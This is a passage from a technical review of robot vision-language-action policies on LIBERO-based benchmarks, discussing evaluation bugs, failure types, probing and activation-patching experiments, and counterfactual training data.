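The policy can still complete the task when the target is moved. Success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies head for a memorised location and don't work out where the object is. That fits the failures at larger distances, but if the units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 0.2 units is about three times the width of a soup can. An arm that ignored the object's position entirely would start missing it well before that.

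One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could also turn the stove on, but when a single instruction combined the two, it consistently failed and produced fragments of familiar movements. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand how the steps fit together. A simpler explanation may be that the second step began from an unfamiliar position. In the demonstrations of turning on the stove, the arm starts from its resting pose and the stove is empty, but in the combined task the arm has just released a bowl there. New starting poses lowered the scores of the ten policies in LIBERO-Plus by an average of 60 points, so the second step might have failed even if the policy had understood the instruction perfectly. A researcher could check this by giving the second instruction alone once the bowl was in place.

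### Which instruction the policies received

LIBERO-PRO's abstract reports that policies scoring over 90% on LIBERO fall to 0.0% under the new conditions, but that figure describes the worst results in the paper. When objects changed position in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. Chen and colleagues later measured 34.2% for π0.5 on the same part of the benchmark.

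The scores for new tasks have a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues' formula for a changed task alters the success predicate but not the instruction, and the released code did the same. The task file contained the new wording, but the evaluation program took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the old wording. Chen and colleagues describe this fault, which affected only two of the benchmark's tests, in an appendix to their September 2026 paper.

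| Test | Instruction the policy received | Task scored | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | original wording | original | repeats the ordinary test |
| New task | original request | new | obeying the instruction leads to failure |
| Swapped positions | original wording, as intended | original | none |
| New object appearance | original wording, as intended | original | none |

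Because the formula and the code agree, the fault probably affected the scores in the October 2025 paper and any later scores produced with the uncorrected code. Policies tested with that code never received the new request, so a score near zero on new tasks is no evidence that they disregarded it. Nor is a high score on reworded instructions evidence that they can handle rewording. Zhou and colleagues call the policies' apparent stability under rewording illusory, and the fault may be another reason to think so.

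Zhou and colleagues also report that a policy fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. If they used the same program for that test, the policy may never have seen the letters. The behaviour is still believable, because Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% on the Object suite with a blank instruction.

LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Chen and colleagues applied the maintainers' recommended fix, which takes the instruction from the task file's contents instead of its name. To check that the new tasks were feasible, they wrote a program that took the object's name from the corrected instruction, looked up the object's exact position in the simulator and moved it to the basket. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the Object suite's new tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. This rules out impossible tasks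 as the main cause of π0.5's failures on that suite, the only one the check covered.

### Scores after the correction

The table gives success rates in per cent over the 500 trials that Chen and colleagues ran for each combination of policy, suite and test. They left out LIBERO-PRO's changes to the surroundings because the public release lacks the files needed to run them.

| Suite | Policy | Ordinary | Reworded | New appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
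|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | π0.5 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Spatial | GR00T N1.7 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| Object | π0.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Object | GR00T N1.7 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal | π0.5 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Goal | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Long | π0.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
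| Long | GR00T N1.7 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Zhou and colleagues' broader claim still holds after the correction. Both policies did much worse when the required movement changed, scoring at least 42 points below their ordinary scores in every test with swapped positions or new tasks. But their scores on new tasks were well above zero, and the two policies scored similarly on new tasks in Spatial. Both also handled most of the rewording once they received it, although LIBERO-Para's harder paraphrases lowered π0.5's score on Goal by about 26 points.

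Swapping positions produced the largest gap between the policies. π0.5 succeeded in between 9.4% and 46.6% of trials, while GR00T N1.7 never exceeded 2.2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because one version of π0.5 had trained on all four suites, while GR00T had a separate version trained on each suite. GR00T's scores on new tasks in the Object, Goal and Long suites are all close to 10%, about what a policy would get if it nearly always completed one of the ten tasks and never the other nine. Such an average would be weak evidence of how it handles new requests in general.

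### What the robot does instead

Chen and colleagues recorded π0.5 in 381 trials and classified what the robot did, to find out whether it failed by doing its old task, doing some other task or flailing about. They made 14 kinds of change across the four suites, such as replacing the verb, object or destination in the instruction, swapping two objects, or moving the target by 10 cm.

One annotator watched every trial, compared the robot's behaviour with the original task, the changed task and the other training tasks, and gave the trial one of seven labels. The table groups these labels into five outcomes.

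| Suite | Trials | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture | Changed task | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| **All** | **381** | **200** | **59** | **5** | **101** | **16** |

When π0.5 failed, it usually performed a familiar behaviour competently instead of the one requested. It did this in 69% of trials, counting the original task, another trained task and mixtures of the two. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in only 4%.

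A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the trials. The two agreed in 90.6% of them about whether the robot had followed familiar behaviour. Some agreement would happen by chance, so Chen and colleagues also report Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For this two-way distinction κ was 0.78, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 58% of trials. It was 0.73 for the five outcomes and 0.61 for the seven original labels, so the 69% figure is more dependable than the finer divisions.

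On the Goal suite, Chen and colleagues also used a computer to find the demonstration whose arm and object paths were closest to those in each trial. That demonstration's task matched the human label in 87 of the 99 trials they could check. *MESA: An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds a related check into a benchmark. According to its project page, the benchmark examines each failed trial for signs that the robot completed a distractor task, and logs any it completed. This takes much less work than having people watch videos, but it would miss a robot that went for the wrong object and dropped it.

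The 69% depends on the mix of changes. Moving the target by 10 cm or rewording the description of where the bowl is could leave the familiar behaviour valid. Excluding trials with these changes raises the share with familiar behaviour to 87% of 291 trials. Neither figure estimates how often a robot would fail in ordinary use.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the verb in a Goal instruction, π0.5 did the original task in 27 of 33 trials. When they changed several parts of the instruction at once, π0.5 did a different trained task in 21 of 30. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so only the words could have caused that switch. The previous section described policies that went for the old target despite a new request. These trials show another type of failure, in which the new words lead the robot to the wrong trained task.

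Changing the destination in the Spatial suite had no such effect. π0.5 still carried out the original placement in all 30 trials. Every Spatial demonstration puts the bowl on the plate, so training there never required the policy to use the destination in the instruction.

Some of the mixtures are relevant to Zhou and colleagues' test of combined steps. In one trial, the instruction asked for two objects in a combination π0.5 hadn't practised. The policy finished a segment from one trained task and then began a segment from another, instead of following the instruction. It could evidently move between familiar segments, at least sometimes, so unfamiliar starting positions weren't its only problem. But there were only five mixtures in 381 trials, too few for a firm conclusion.

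GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 trials, did what the change required in 14% and moved incoherently in 13%. Most of the incoherent trials were on Goal, where it did what the change required in only 1 of 120 trials. Two quite different policies therefore mostly followed familiar behaviour, although GR00T was more likely to move incoherently.

### Following the wrong object with the cameras

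The Object trials separate choosing a target from reaching it. Chen and colleagues kept the instruction and changed only where things stood.

In 30 trials, the target was swapped with another item. If the robot was asked for soup, for example, the soup might now stand where the sauce had been. π0.5 repeated its original behaviour in 25 of these trials and made the right change in three. In another 30 trials, the target was moved by 10 cm without a swap, and π0.5 adjusted correctly in 25.

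They then combined the two changes in nine trials. In the soup example, this would put the sauce 10 cm from the soup's usual place, leaving that place empty. A policy replaying fixed coordinates would close its gripper on the empty spot, while one that found the named object would go to the soup. In all nine trials, π0.5 instead went to the wrong item in its shifted position and picked it up.

This is good evidence that π0.5 used the cameras to guide its hand to an object that the instruction hadn't named. Nine trials is a small sample, and nine out of nine is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, but even that rate would be hard to explain if the policy were replaying a fixed path.

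Chen and colleagues think these trials show the combination mentioned earlier, in which the instruction selects a familiar movement and the camera input adjusts it. Their formal model and their tests of π0.5's internal state support this interpretation, but the nine trials alone don't rule out others. The instruction and most of the scene were both familiar, so either could have led the arm to that part of the table. The Goal trials, in which new words triggered other trained tasks, are better evidence of the instruction's role.

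### Memorised positions or familiar tasks

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to memorised positions, while Chen and colleagues attribute them to memorised behaviours that the policy still adjusts based on what it sees. The two explanations fit different policies and tests.

Memorised positions are a reasonable explanation for why OpenVLA and π0 failed at larger displacements. Both stopped succeeding once the object had moved far enough, and both scored zero when positions changed in the Goal suite. It is less clear that they ignore small movements. If Zhou and colleagues' units are metres, both policies still had some success in a range that includes a 10 cm shift. Chen and colleagues didn't give either policy the swapped-and-shifted test, so we don't know whether OpenVLA or π0 would also follow the wrong object.

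π0.5 doesn't fit an account of fixed positions. It tracked small shifts, and it succeeded in 46.6% of Spatial trials and 34.2% of Goal trials after a swap. Those successes are also more than an account based purely on familiar behaviours would predict, since π0.5 must sometimes have found the object or destination it needed in its new place.

GR00T N1.7 fits Zhou and colleagues' description more closely. It almost never succeeded after a swap, and it did what the change required in only 11 of the 69 Object trials. Even if all 11 were among the 30 trials with a 10 cm shift, it coped with such shifts much less often than π0.5 did.

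The explanations may also differ less than they seem. Suppose a policy heads for the usual place and then uses the wrist camera to correct its approach to whatever object is there. It would handle a 10 cm shift, pick up the wrong object after a swap, and miss the target if the target moved too far to correct for. Policies could then differ mainly in how large a shift they can correct for. This would explain both the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' displacement test and the nine trials in which π0.5 followed the wrong item.

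### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination of parts that training covered separately. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* presents the LIBERO-Gen benchmark, which tests this at a level between familiar conditions and entirely new domains. π0.5, the best of the policies, had a success rate of 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations.

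On LIBERO-Gen, π0.5 succeeded about three times as often on spatial combinations as on task combinations. But on LIBERO-PRO, its average success rates for swapped positions and new tasks are almost the same, at about 27% and 26%. The gap between new arrangements and new tasks evidently depends a great deal on which ones a benchmark includes.

A fair criticism of most of these tests is that LIBERO's training data are too narrow for models to learn to do better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected new data for *LIBERO-X*. People using a virtual-reality headset recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, an average of six per scene. The task in one scene might be to close a drawer, put a green bowl in it or put a yellow bowl on a plate, so a model can no longer infer the task from the scene alone.

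Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on these data and tested them at five levels. Each level keeps the earlier changes and adds another:

1. Objects start slightly away from their training positions.
2. They start much further away.
3. The arrangement changes, for example by swapping the target with another object, and irrelevant objects appear.
4. Objects change colour, texture or size, some targets belong to unfamiliar categories, and lookalikes appear.
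5. The instruction uses different words for the same task.

The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
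| Average | 39.4 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

The largest drop, 12.7 points, came with the new arrangements at Level 3. The added objects may have contributed, but Fei and colleagues found that extra objects reduced several policies' performance only slightly, so the swaps are probably the main cause. Even with more varied training, the policies evidently still depended on where objects were.

Drops in percentage points are misleading at the higher levels because the policies have fewer successes left to lose. Rewording lowered the average success rate by about 3.3 points, which Wang and colleagues call modest, but the rate had already fallen to 11.5%, so rewording removed more than a quarter of the remaining successes. The new arrangements still had the largest effect by this measure, removing about 43%.

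At Level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with confusing lookalikes and 7.2% with unfamiliar objects. The other four policies succeeded in between 0.8% and 2.1% of trials with unfamiliar objects. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vision-language model's knowledge of such objects isn't reaching the part of the policy that controls the arm. The trials with unfamiliar objects also included the earlier changes in position and arrangement, so they don't isolate recognition, but the lookalike trials included the same changes and had higher success rates. On tasks with three or more steps, nearly every policy's success rate fell close to zero.

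Sparse training data and a tight time limit may help explain why scores were low even at Level 1, where conditions are close to training. LIBERO-X has 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO. The robot also had only 1.1 times as long as a person took on average. Scores rose when the limit was relaxed, levelling off at about 1.3 times. Some failures therefore come from slow or clumsy execution, so LIBERO-X can't be used to estimate how often policies choose the wrong thing.

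Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 LIBERO-Plus demonstrations. It scored 0.9% at Level 1, while the version trained on their LIBERO-X demonstrations scored 29.0%. They conclude that variety in the movements matters more than the number of demonstrations. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence, because only the LIBERO-X version was trained on the benchmark's own tasks.

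### Separating decisions from movements

With most of the benchmarks above, researchers have to infer from the robot's behaviour whether it chose the wrong thing or handled the right thing badly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has built a simulated world that lets researchers study these two kinds of failure separately. Ai2's *ToyBlocks*, published in November 2026, describes a robot arm and a table of blocks marked with pictures and letters. The robot can push, flip and stack the blocks, and may need to turn one over to see a hidden face before deciding where it goes.

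A high-level reasoning model decides what to do, and a low-level action model controls the arm. Ai2 generates the demonstrations automatically. It trains short skills by trial and error in simulation, where the software can read each block's exact position, and a planner then puts the skills in order. Researchers can add more examples of a skill, such as pushing or flipping, and test the models on tasks they kept out of training. LIBERO's fixed set of demonstrations makes it much harder to change one part of the training and measure the effect.

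The early results on a physical arm show why the separation is useful. According to WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report, models trained only in the simulation succeeded at single actions in 81% of trials. A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *ToyBlocks* (2026), reports that the robot completed whole tasks in 15 of 30 trials under the easy condition. If an easy task took three actions and each had an independent 81% chance of success, the robot would complete about 53% of tasks even if it never made a wrong decision. That is close to the observed 50%, so imperfect movements alone could explain the failures, and the whole-task score is not evidence of poor planning.

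## Measurements and interventions inside the policy

When a robot brings soup after someone asks for sauce, the word "sauce" may not have reached the part of the policy that controls the arm, or it may have reached it without affecting the choice of target. These two faults produce the same behaviour but would need different remedies. Researchers therefore examine the numbers a policy computes between its inputs and its actions, and sometimes overwrite them to see whether the arm does something else.

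These policies are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every image patch and every word, and the next layer takes those lists as input.

### Reading the request from the hidden states

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a policy's hidden states while leaving the policy unchanged. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

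Jiang and colleagues made 60 combinations by pairing each of LIBERO's ten Object scenes with six requests, and built 36 more from six physical scenes. For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they averaged the hidden states over the words of the instruction and trained one probe to identify the requested object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore not erased the request from the hidden states, even though these policies mostly went for the old target.

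This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the probe reads the hidden states at the positions where the words went in. It can succeed if the layers merely keep "milk" distinguishable from "butter", even if the policy hasn't connected the word with a carton on the table. The scene result is more surprising. The instruction doesn't describe the scene, so that information must have moved from the image into the word positions.

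Probes can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random label and training a probe to predict it. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its part-of-speech score by recognising individual words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, a researcher can't tell whether the probe found the property of interest or something incidental.

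Jiang and colleagues' target probe would probably have very low selectivity, because its task is to recognise a word. A probe that can distinguish ten grocery names can also learn any labels assigned to those names.

Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the policy uses the information the probe detects. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, the original model f maps an input x to an output y, while the probe g maps an intermediate state f_l(x) to some property z. Researchers train g separately from f, so g's accuracy cannot establish whether the rest of f depends on z.

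*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested several policies with correct, blank, negated and otherwise altered instructions. A linear probe identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but π0.5 still did its task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to. LIBERO's demonstrations include no prohibitions, so π0.5 had little opportunity to learn how to respond to one.

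### How the words reach the actions

To test whether a new instruction affects the calculation of actions, Jiang and colleagues used a layerwise action readout. They took the policy's own final step, which turns a hidden state into an action, and applied it early, at every layer and at every step of refining noise into movement. They then compared the resulting actions â under a new instruction q with those under the original:

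D = (1/d) ‖â_q − â_original‖²,

where d is the number of values compared. The images, arm position and starting noise were the same for both instructions, so any difference came from the words.

In all four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, including both world-action models, naming an absent object generally changed the predicted actions least, naming another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. The words therefore affect the predicted actions, but D measures only how far the prediction moves, not whether it moves towards the sauce. Random sentences had the largest effect, which suggests that much of D is disruption. They also used only one successful run per policy, so the ordering may not hold on other tasks.

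A third measurement concerns attention, the operation by which one position in the network takes in information from others. Each position sends a vector, and the receiving position adds these vectors up with different weights. Jiang and colleagues summed the weighted vectors e_ij that each source position j sends to an action position i, over all layers, and computed j's share as

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖.

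In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the physical robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. In GR00T N1.7, it was about 12% to 23.4%. Jiang and colleagues call this contribution weak, but a quarter doesn't seem weak when the input has a dozen or so words and hundreds of image patches. Even a tiny share can matter, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence on RoboTwin lowered π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

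The share also misses indirect influence. If information from the instruction enters the image positions in an early layer and reaches the action positions through them, the share counts it as influence from the image.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the routes by blocking the action positions' access to the text, the earlier exchange of information between images and text, or both. The table shows success rates (%) over 200 trials per suite.

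| Policy | Blocked route | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | text to actions | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | between images and text | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | both of the above | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | images to actions | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | none | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
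| OpenVLA | text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | between images and text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | images to actions | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

On Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.5% of trials when its action positions couldn't attend to the text. When image and text positions couldn't attend to each other, success fell to 11.5%, close to chance. The instruction evidently reaches π0.5's actions through the image positions. A small share of direct attention to the text is therefore poor evidence that language has little influence. Shi and colleagues describe the role of language in π0.5 as limited, but that description fits the Goal results poorly.

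OpenVLA failed completely without the direct route, probably because its image positions can't take in information from the instruction. The image patches come before the instruction, and each position can attend only to earlier ones.

Blocking a route can also harm performance in ways unrelated to the information the route carries. On Long, π0.5 scored 39.0% with one route blocked and 0.0% with the other blocked, but 71.5% with both blocked. If the losses came only from missing information, blocking both routes should have been at least as harmful as blocking either one. Blocking only the words of the instruction, and not the markers that begin and end the text, lowered π0.5's score by only 1.3 points on average, so the markers probably account for most of the drop to 39.0%. Shi and colleagues caution that these tests show which routes are necessary under a particular intervention, and that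 the failures they cause may differ from those that occur naturally.

### What fine-tuning changes

After fine-tuning, the request may still be readable from the hidden states but make up a smaller part of what they represent. Jiang and colleagues looked for this in the same scene and request combinations. They first used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data on a flat map where similar items tend to be close together. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's instruction states clustered by requested object. Afterwards, they still did so in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers and were more scattered in the last.

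Such maps can mislead, so they also measured the change. They described the states before and after fine-tuning with the same 12 components, or recurring patterns of activity, and asked how well the scene and the requested object predicted the strength of each one. If R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, then

U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

is the share that only the scene explains, and U_target is the corresponding share for the requested object. In LIBERO, U_scene rose and U_target fell for all 12 components at every layer they analysed from the second onward. Representative layers from the physical scenes showed the same shift, as did GR00T N1.7.

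This is compatible with near-perfect probe accuracy, because a probe needs only a consistent difference between "soup" and "sauce", however small, and can ignore larger differences between scenes. The later layers of the policy may not separate that small difference from the larger ones.

We would expect this shift if fine-tuning had taught the policy to infer the task from the scene. But the evidence is only correlational, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and there is no comparison with the same model fine-tuned on data with many requests per scene. That comparison would show whether the one-to-one pairing of scenes and requests causes the shift or whether any fine-tuning does.

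They also give an example of how the link between word and object may fail. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked it up. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Which familiar task the policy will perform

Probes for the requested object can't explain why a policy sometimes switches to a third task that nobody asked for. Chen and colleagues examined 45 such trials from their labelled failures on the Goal suite to see whether π0.5's internal state already resembled the state for the task it went on to perform.

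In π0.5, the action expert computes movements using the key-value cache, which is the stored output of the vision-language part. For each failed trial, the researchers computed ten more caches from the same image, one for each trained instruction, and ranked them by their similarity to the failed trial's cache.

When tasks were ranked using the cache, the task the robot actually performed came first in 34 of the 45 trials and in the top three in 43. Guessing would put it first in four or five. Comparing only the words that the instructions shared put it first in 22, so the cache predicted the mistake better than the wording did. In a control that mixed scenes, the cache put it first in only 7, probably because differences between images outweighed differences between instructions.

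The gap between 34 and 22 shows that the cache contains more than surface wording, but counting shared words is a crude baseline because it treats "stove" and "cooker" as unrelated. A language model that compared the instructions by meaning, without seeing the scene, might also have done better than 22.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether instruction-dependent differences in the cache affect the action. At a single decision, they kept the image fixed but gave the action expert the cache for a different instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the demonstrated movement for that instruction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.)

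### Inserting another task's state

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the cache at every decision, because changing one decision doesn't show that the arm would end up somewhere else. They ran π0.5 in one Object scene with its usual instruction, but gave the action expert a cache computed from another task's first image and instruction. If the robot was in the soup scene, for example, the inserted cache might come from the sauce task. They tried all 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also in the first scene, with four trials each. GR00T N1.7 has no such cache, so they replaced the features that its action module reads.

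| Policy | Ended nearer the inserted task's object | Same measure without replacement | Completed the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 109 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 121 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Both policies completed the original task in all 200 control trials but never after the replacement. This is causal evidence that the state passed to the action module helps determine where the arm goes.

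It is much weaker evidence about language. The inserted state came from an image as well as an instruction, so either could have redirected the arm. The state also stayed frozen at the start of the other task, so the policy had no current images of the scene. That alone could explain why no robot finished the inserted task.

The results also varied more between pairs than between trials of the same pair. With π0.5, the arm moved towards the new object in all four trials for 25 pairs and in none for 21, so the experiment is closer to 50 independent observations than to 200. Fourteen of the 19 pairs that never worked for GR00T also never worked for π0.5. The arm may have headed for where the object stood in the inserted image, in which case it would end near the object only in pairs where the object stood in a similar place in both scenes.

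In a smaller test on recordings from a physical arm, Chen and colleagues measured the effects of the instruction and the image separately. Across three trained policies, swapping only the instruction inside the cache redirected the predicted movement in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the image did so in about a fifth. The instruction evidently had the larger effect in this test, although the arm never carried out the predicted movements.

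### Fixed coordinates or visible objects

Grant and colleagues interpret a similar experiment very differently. They recorded the hidden states inside the action expert during one task and inserted them at every step of another. To score the result, they compared each action with the recorded task A and the current task B:

Δ = cos(action, A) − cos(action, B).

The override rate is the share of steps with Δ above 0.05, excluding near ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). It was 99.6% for π0.5, 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

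The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because chance is about 50%. Inserting random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5 gave 45.5% over 200 trials. SmolVLA's figure averages two very different results, 78.6% for insertions into its action expert and 25.6% for insertions into its vision-language part.

On a physical arm, the inserted states made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed there, whether or not anything was in its grasp. They conclude that policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' trials, in which π0.5 usually followed a target moved by 10 cm.

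The contradiction mostly disappears once we consider where Grant and colleagues inserted the recorded states. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's 18-layer action expert, at every action position. If they number the layers from zero, as they do for GR00T, those are the last two, and the model computes almost nothing after them. Inserting recorded states there would then be close to replaying the recorded movement, and even a policy that located objects perfectly would go to the old coordinates. Without the insertion, Grant and colleagues' robot went to the displaced object, as Chen and colleagues would predict.

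The paper also describes a policy that dropped the soup off the table after the basket had moved five centimetres. This is better evidence that a policy relies on fixed coordinates, because the task involves no insertion. A policy could track the object it picks up and still put it down at a memorised location.

The studies agree more closely about where the instruction has its effect. When Grant and colleagues blanked the instruction, π0.5's success on Goal fell to 6.0%. It rose to 80.0% when they restored the vision-language part's activity from a run with the full instruction. In four of the five VLA models, editing the vision-language computation at the instruction positions was enough to select the right goal without any instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task were not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. These results fit Shi and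 colleagues' finding that π0.5 needs the instruction while it processes the images but not afterwards.

Grant and colleagues also conclude that policies use language only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. That describes the Object suite fairly well, but it doesn't explain the Goal trials in which new words led π0.5 to perform the wrong familiar task.

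## What changes when the training data or inference method changes

Jiang and colleagues showed that the scene takes up a larger share of π0.5's hidden states after fine-tuning. They did not show that the one-to-one pairing of scenes and requests causes this. Retraining a policy on different data tests the cause more directly. If a policy fails because its demonstrations never required it to make some distinction, demonstrations that do require it should help more than extra copies of the old ones or more varied lighting. Most of the improvement should be in tasks that depend on that distinction.

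### One instruction, two correct movements

Chen and colleagues designed Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) for policies that associate each instruction with one familiar movement. "Equivariant" here means that the action should change in step with the scene. The method trains on pairs of demonstrations,

(s, l, a) and (s′, l, a′),

in which the instruction l is the same but the scenes s and s′ require different movements a and a′. If the soup is on the left in one scene and on the right in the other, the word "soup" no longer determines where to reach, so the policy has to use the image.

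For LIBERO, the second half of each pair was made by mirroring a training scene and the gripper's path through it, and sometimes shifting objects as well. A controller then replayed the new path in the simulator, and the recording was kept only if the replay completed the task.

Ordinary training draws examples independently, so the two halves of a pair usually contribute to different updates of the policy. Chen and colleagues also tried putting both halves in the same update and adding their errors:

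L_ECT = E[L(s, l, a) + L(s′, l, a′)],

where L is the usual imitation loss. The formula adds no new penalty and changes only which examples the policy learns from together.

π0.5 was trained in three ways, with the same number of steps and examples per update, to separate the effect of the new data from that of the paired loss. The table shows success rates (%), averaged over three training runs, after two objects or destinations swapped positions.

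| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 |
| With ECT data | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56.1 |
| With ECT data and paired loss | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

Of the rise from 36% to 59%, about 20 points came from the data and about three from the loss. More demonstrations of the original kind did not help. When Chen and colleagues used all of LIBERO's demonstrations instead of 25%, average success after swaps fell from 35.9% to 33.7%. Further training of the standard policy on the original tasks by trial and error changed its scores on swaps and new tasks by less than four points.

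ECT barely affected robustness. Average success went from 94% to 95% with reworded instructions and from 81% to 80% with altered objects. Training can therefore improve adaptation to new layouts without changing robustness much.

Success at new goals rose only from 21% to 28%. This is roughly as expected, because the demonstrations in a mirrored soup scene still only ever fetch soup. The pairs make it harder to infer the movement from the instruction, but a policy can still infer the task from the scene. The paired loss didn't help here either, since the new data alone reached about 30%.

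Some of the best evidence for the missing-distinction explanation comes from a case where ECT had no effect. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination in the Spatial suite's instructions, the official π0.5 still put the bowl at the original destination in 29 of 30 trials, while the ECT version did so in only three. When they changed the object's name instead, both versions still picked up the bowl. Across the four suites, the ECT data show the same destination in different places, but every Spatial instruction names the same bowl, so nothing in that suite trains the policy to use the object's name.

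This comparison isn't fully controlled, because training updated all of the official model's parameters but left the ECT version's language model frozen. Abandoning the old placement is also easier than completing the new one. But across all 381 labelled trials, the share in which the robot did what the change required, or came close, rose from 27% to 48%.

The size of the benefit depends on how the policy is trained. When Chen and colleagues trained all of π0.5's parameters with ECT, its success rate after swaps was 17 to 26 points higher than the official model's on three suites but only 1.6 points higher on Goal.

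### Why front-to-back mirroring failed

On the Object suite, Chen and colleagues first tried mirroring each scene front to back, and π0.5's success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring changed where the arm needed to reach but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. The policy therefore saw similar images with the same instruction but different correct movements, so it could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the images gave it little help in choosing between them.

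A policy that picked one of the two movements at random and stuck to it would still succeed about half the time. The policy may have scored lower because it chose again with each action chunk and sometimes changed direction partway.

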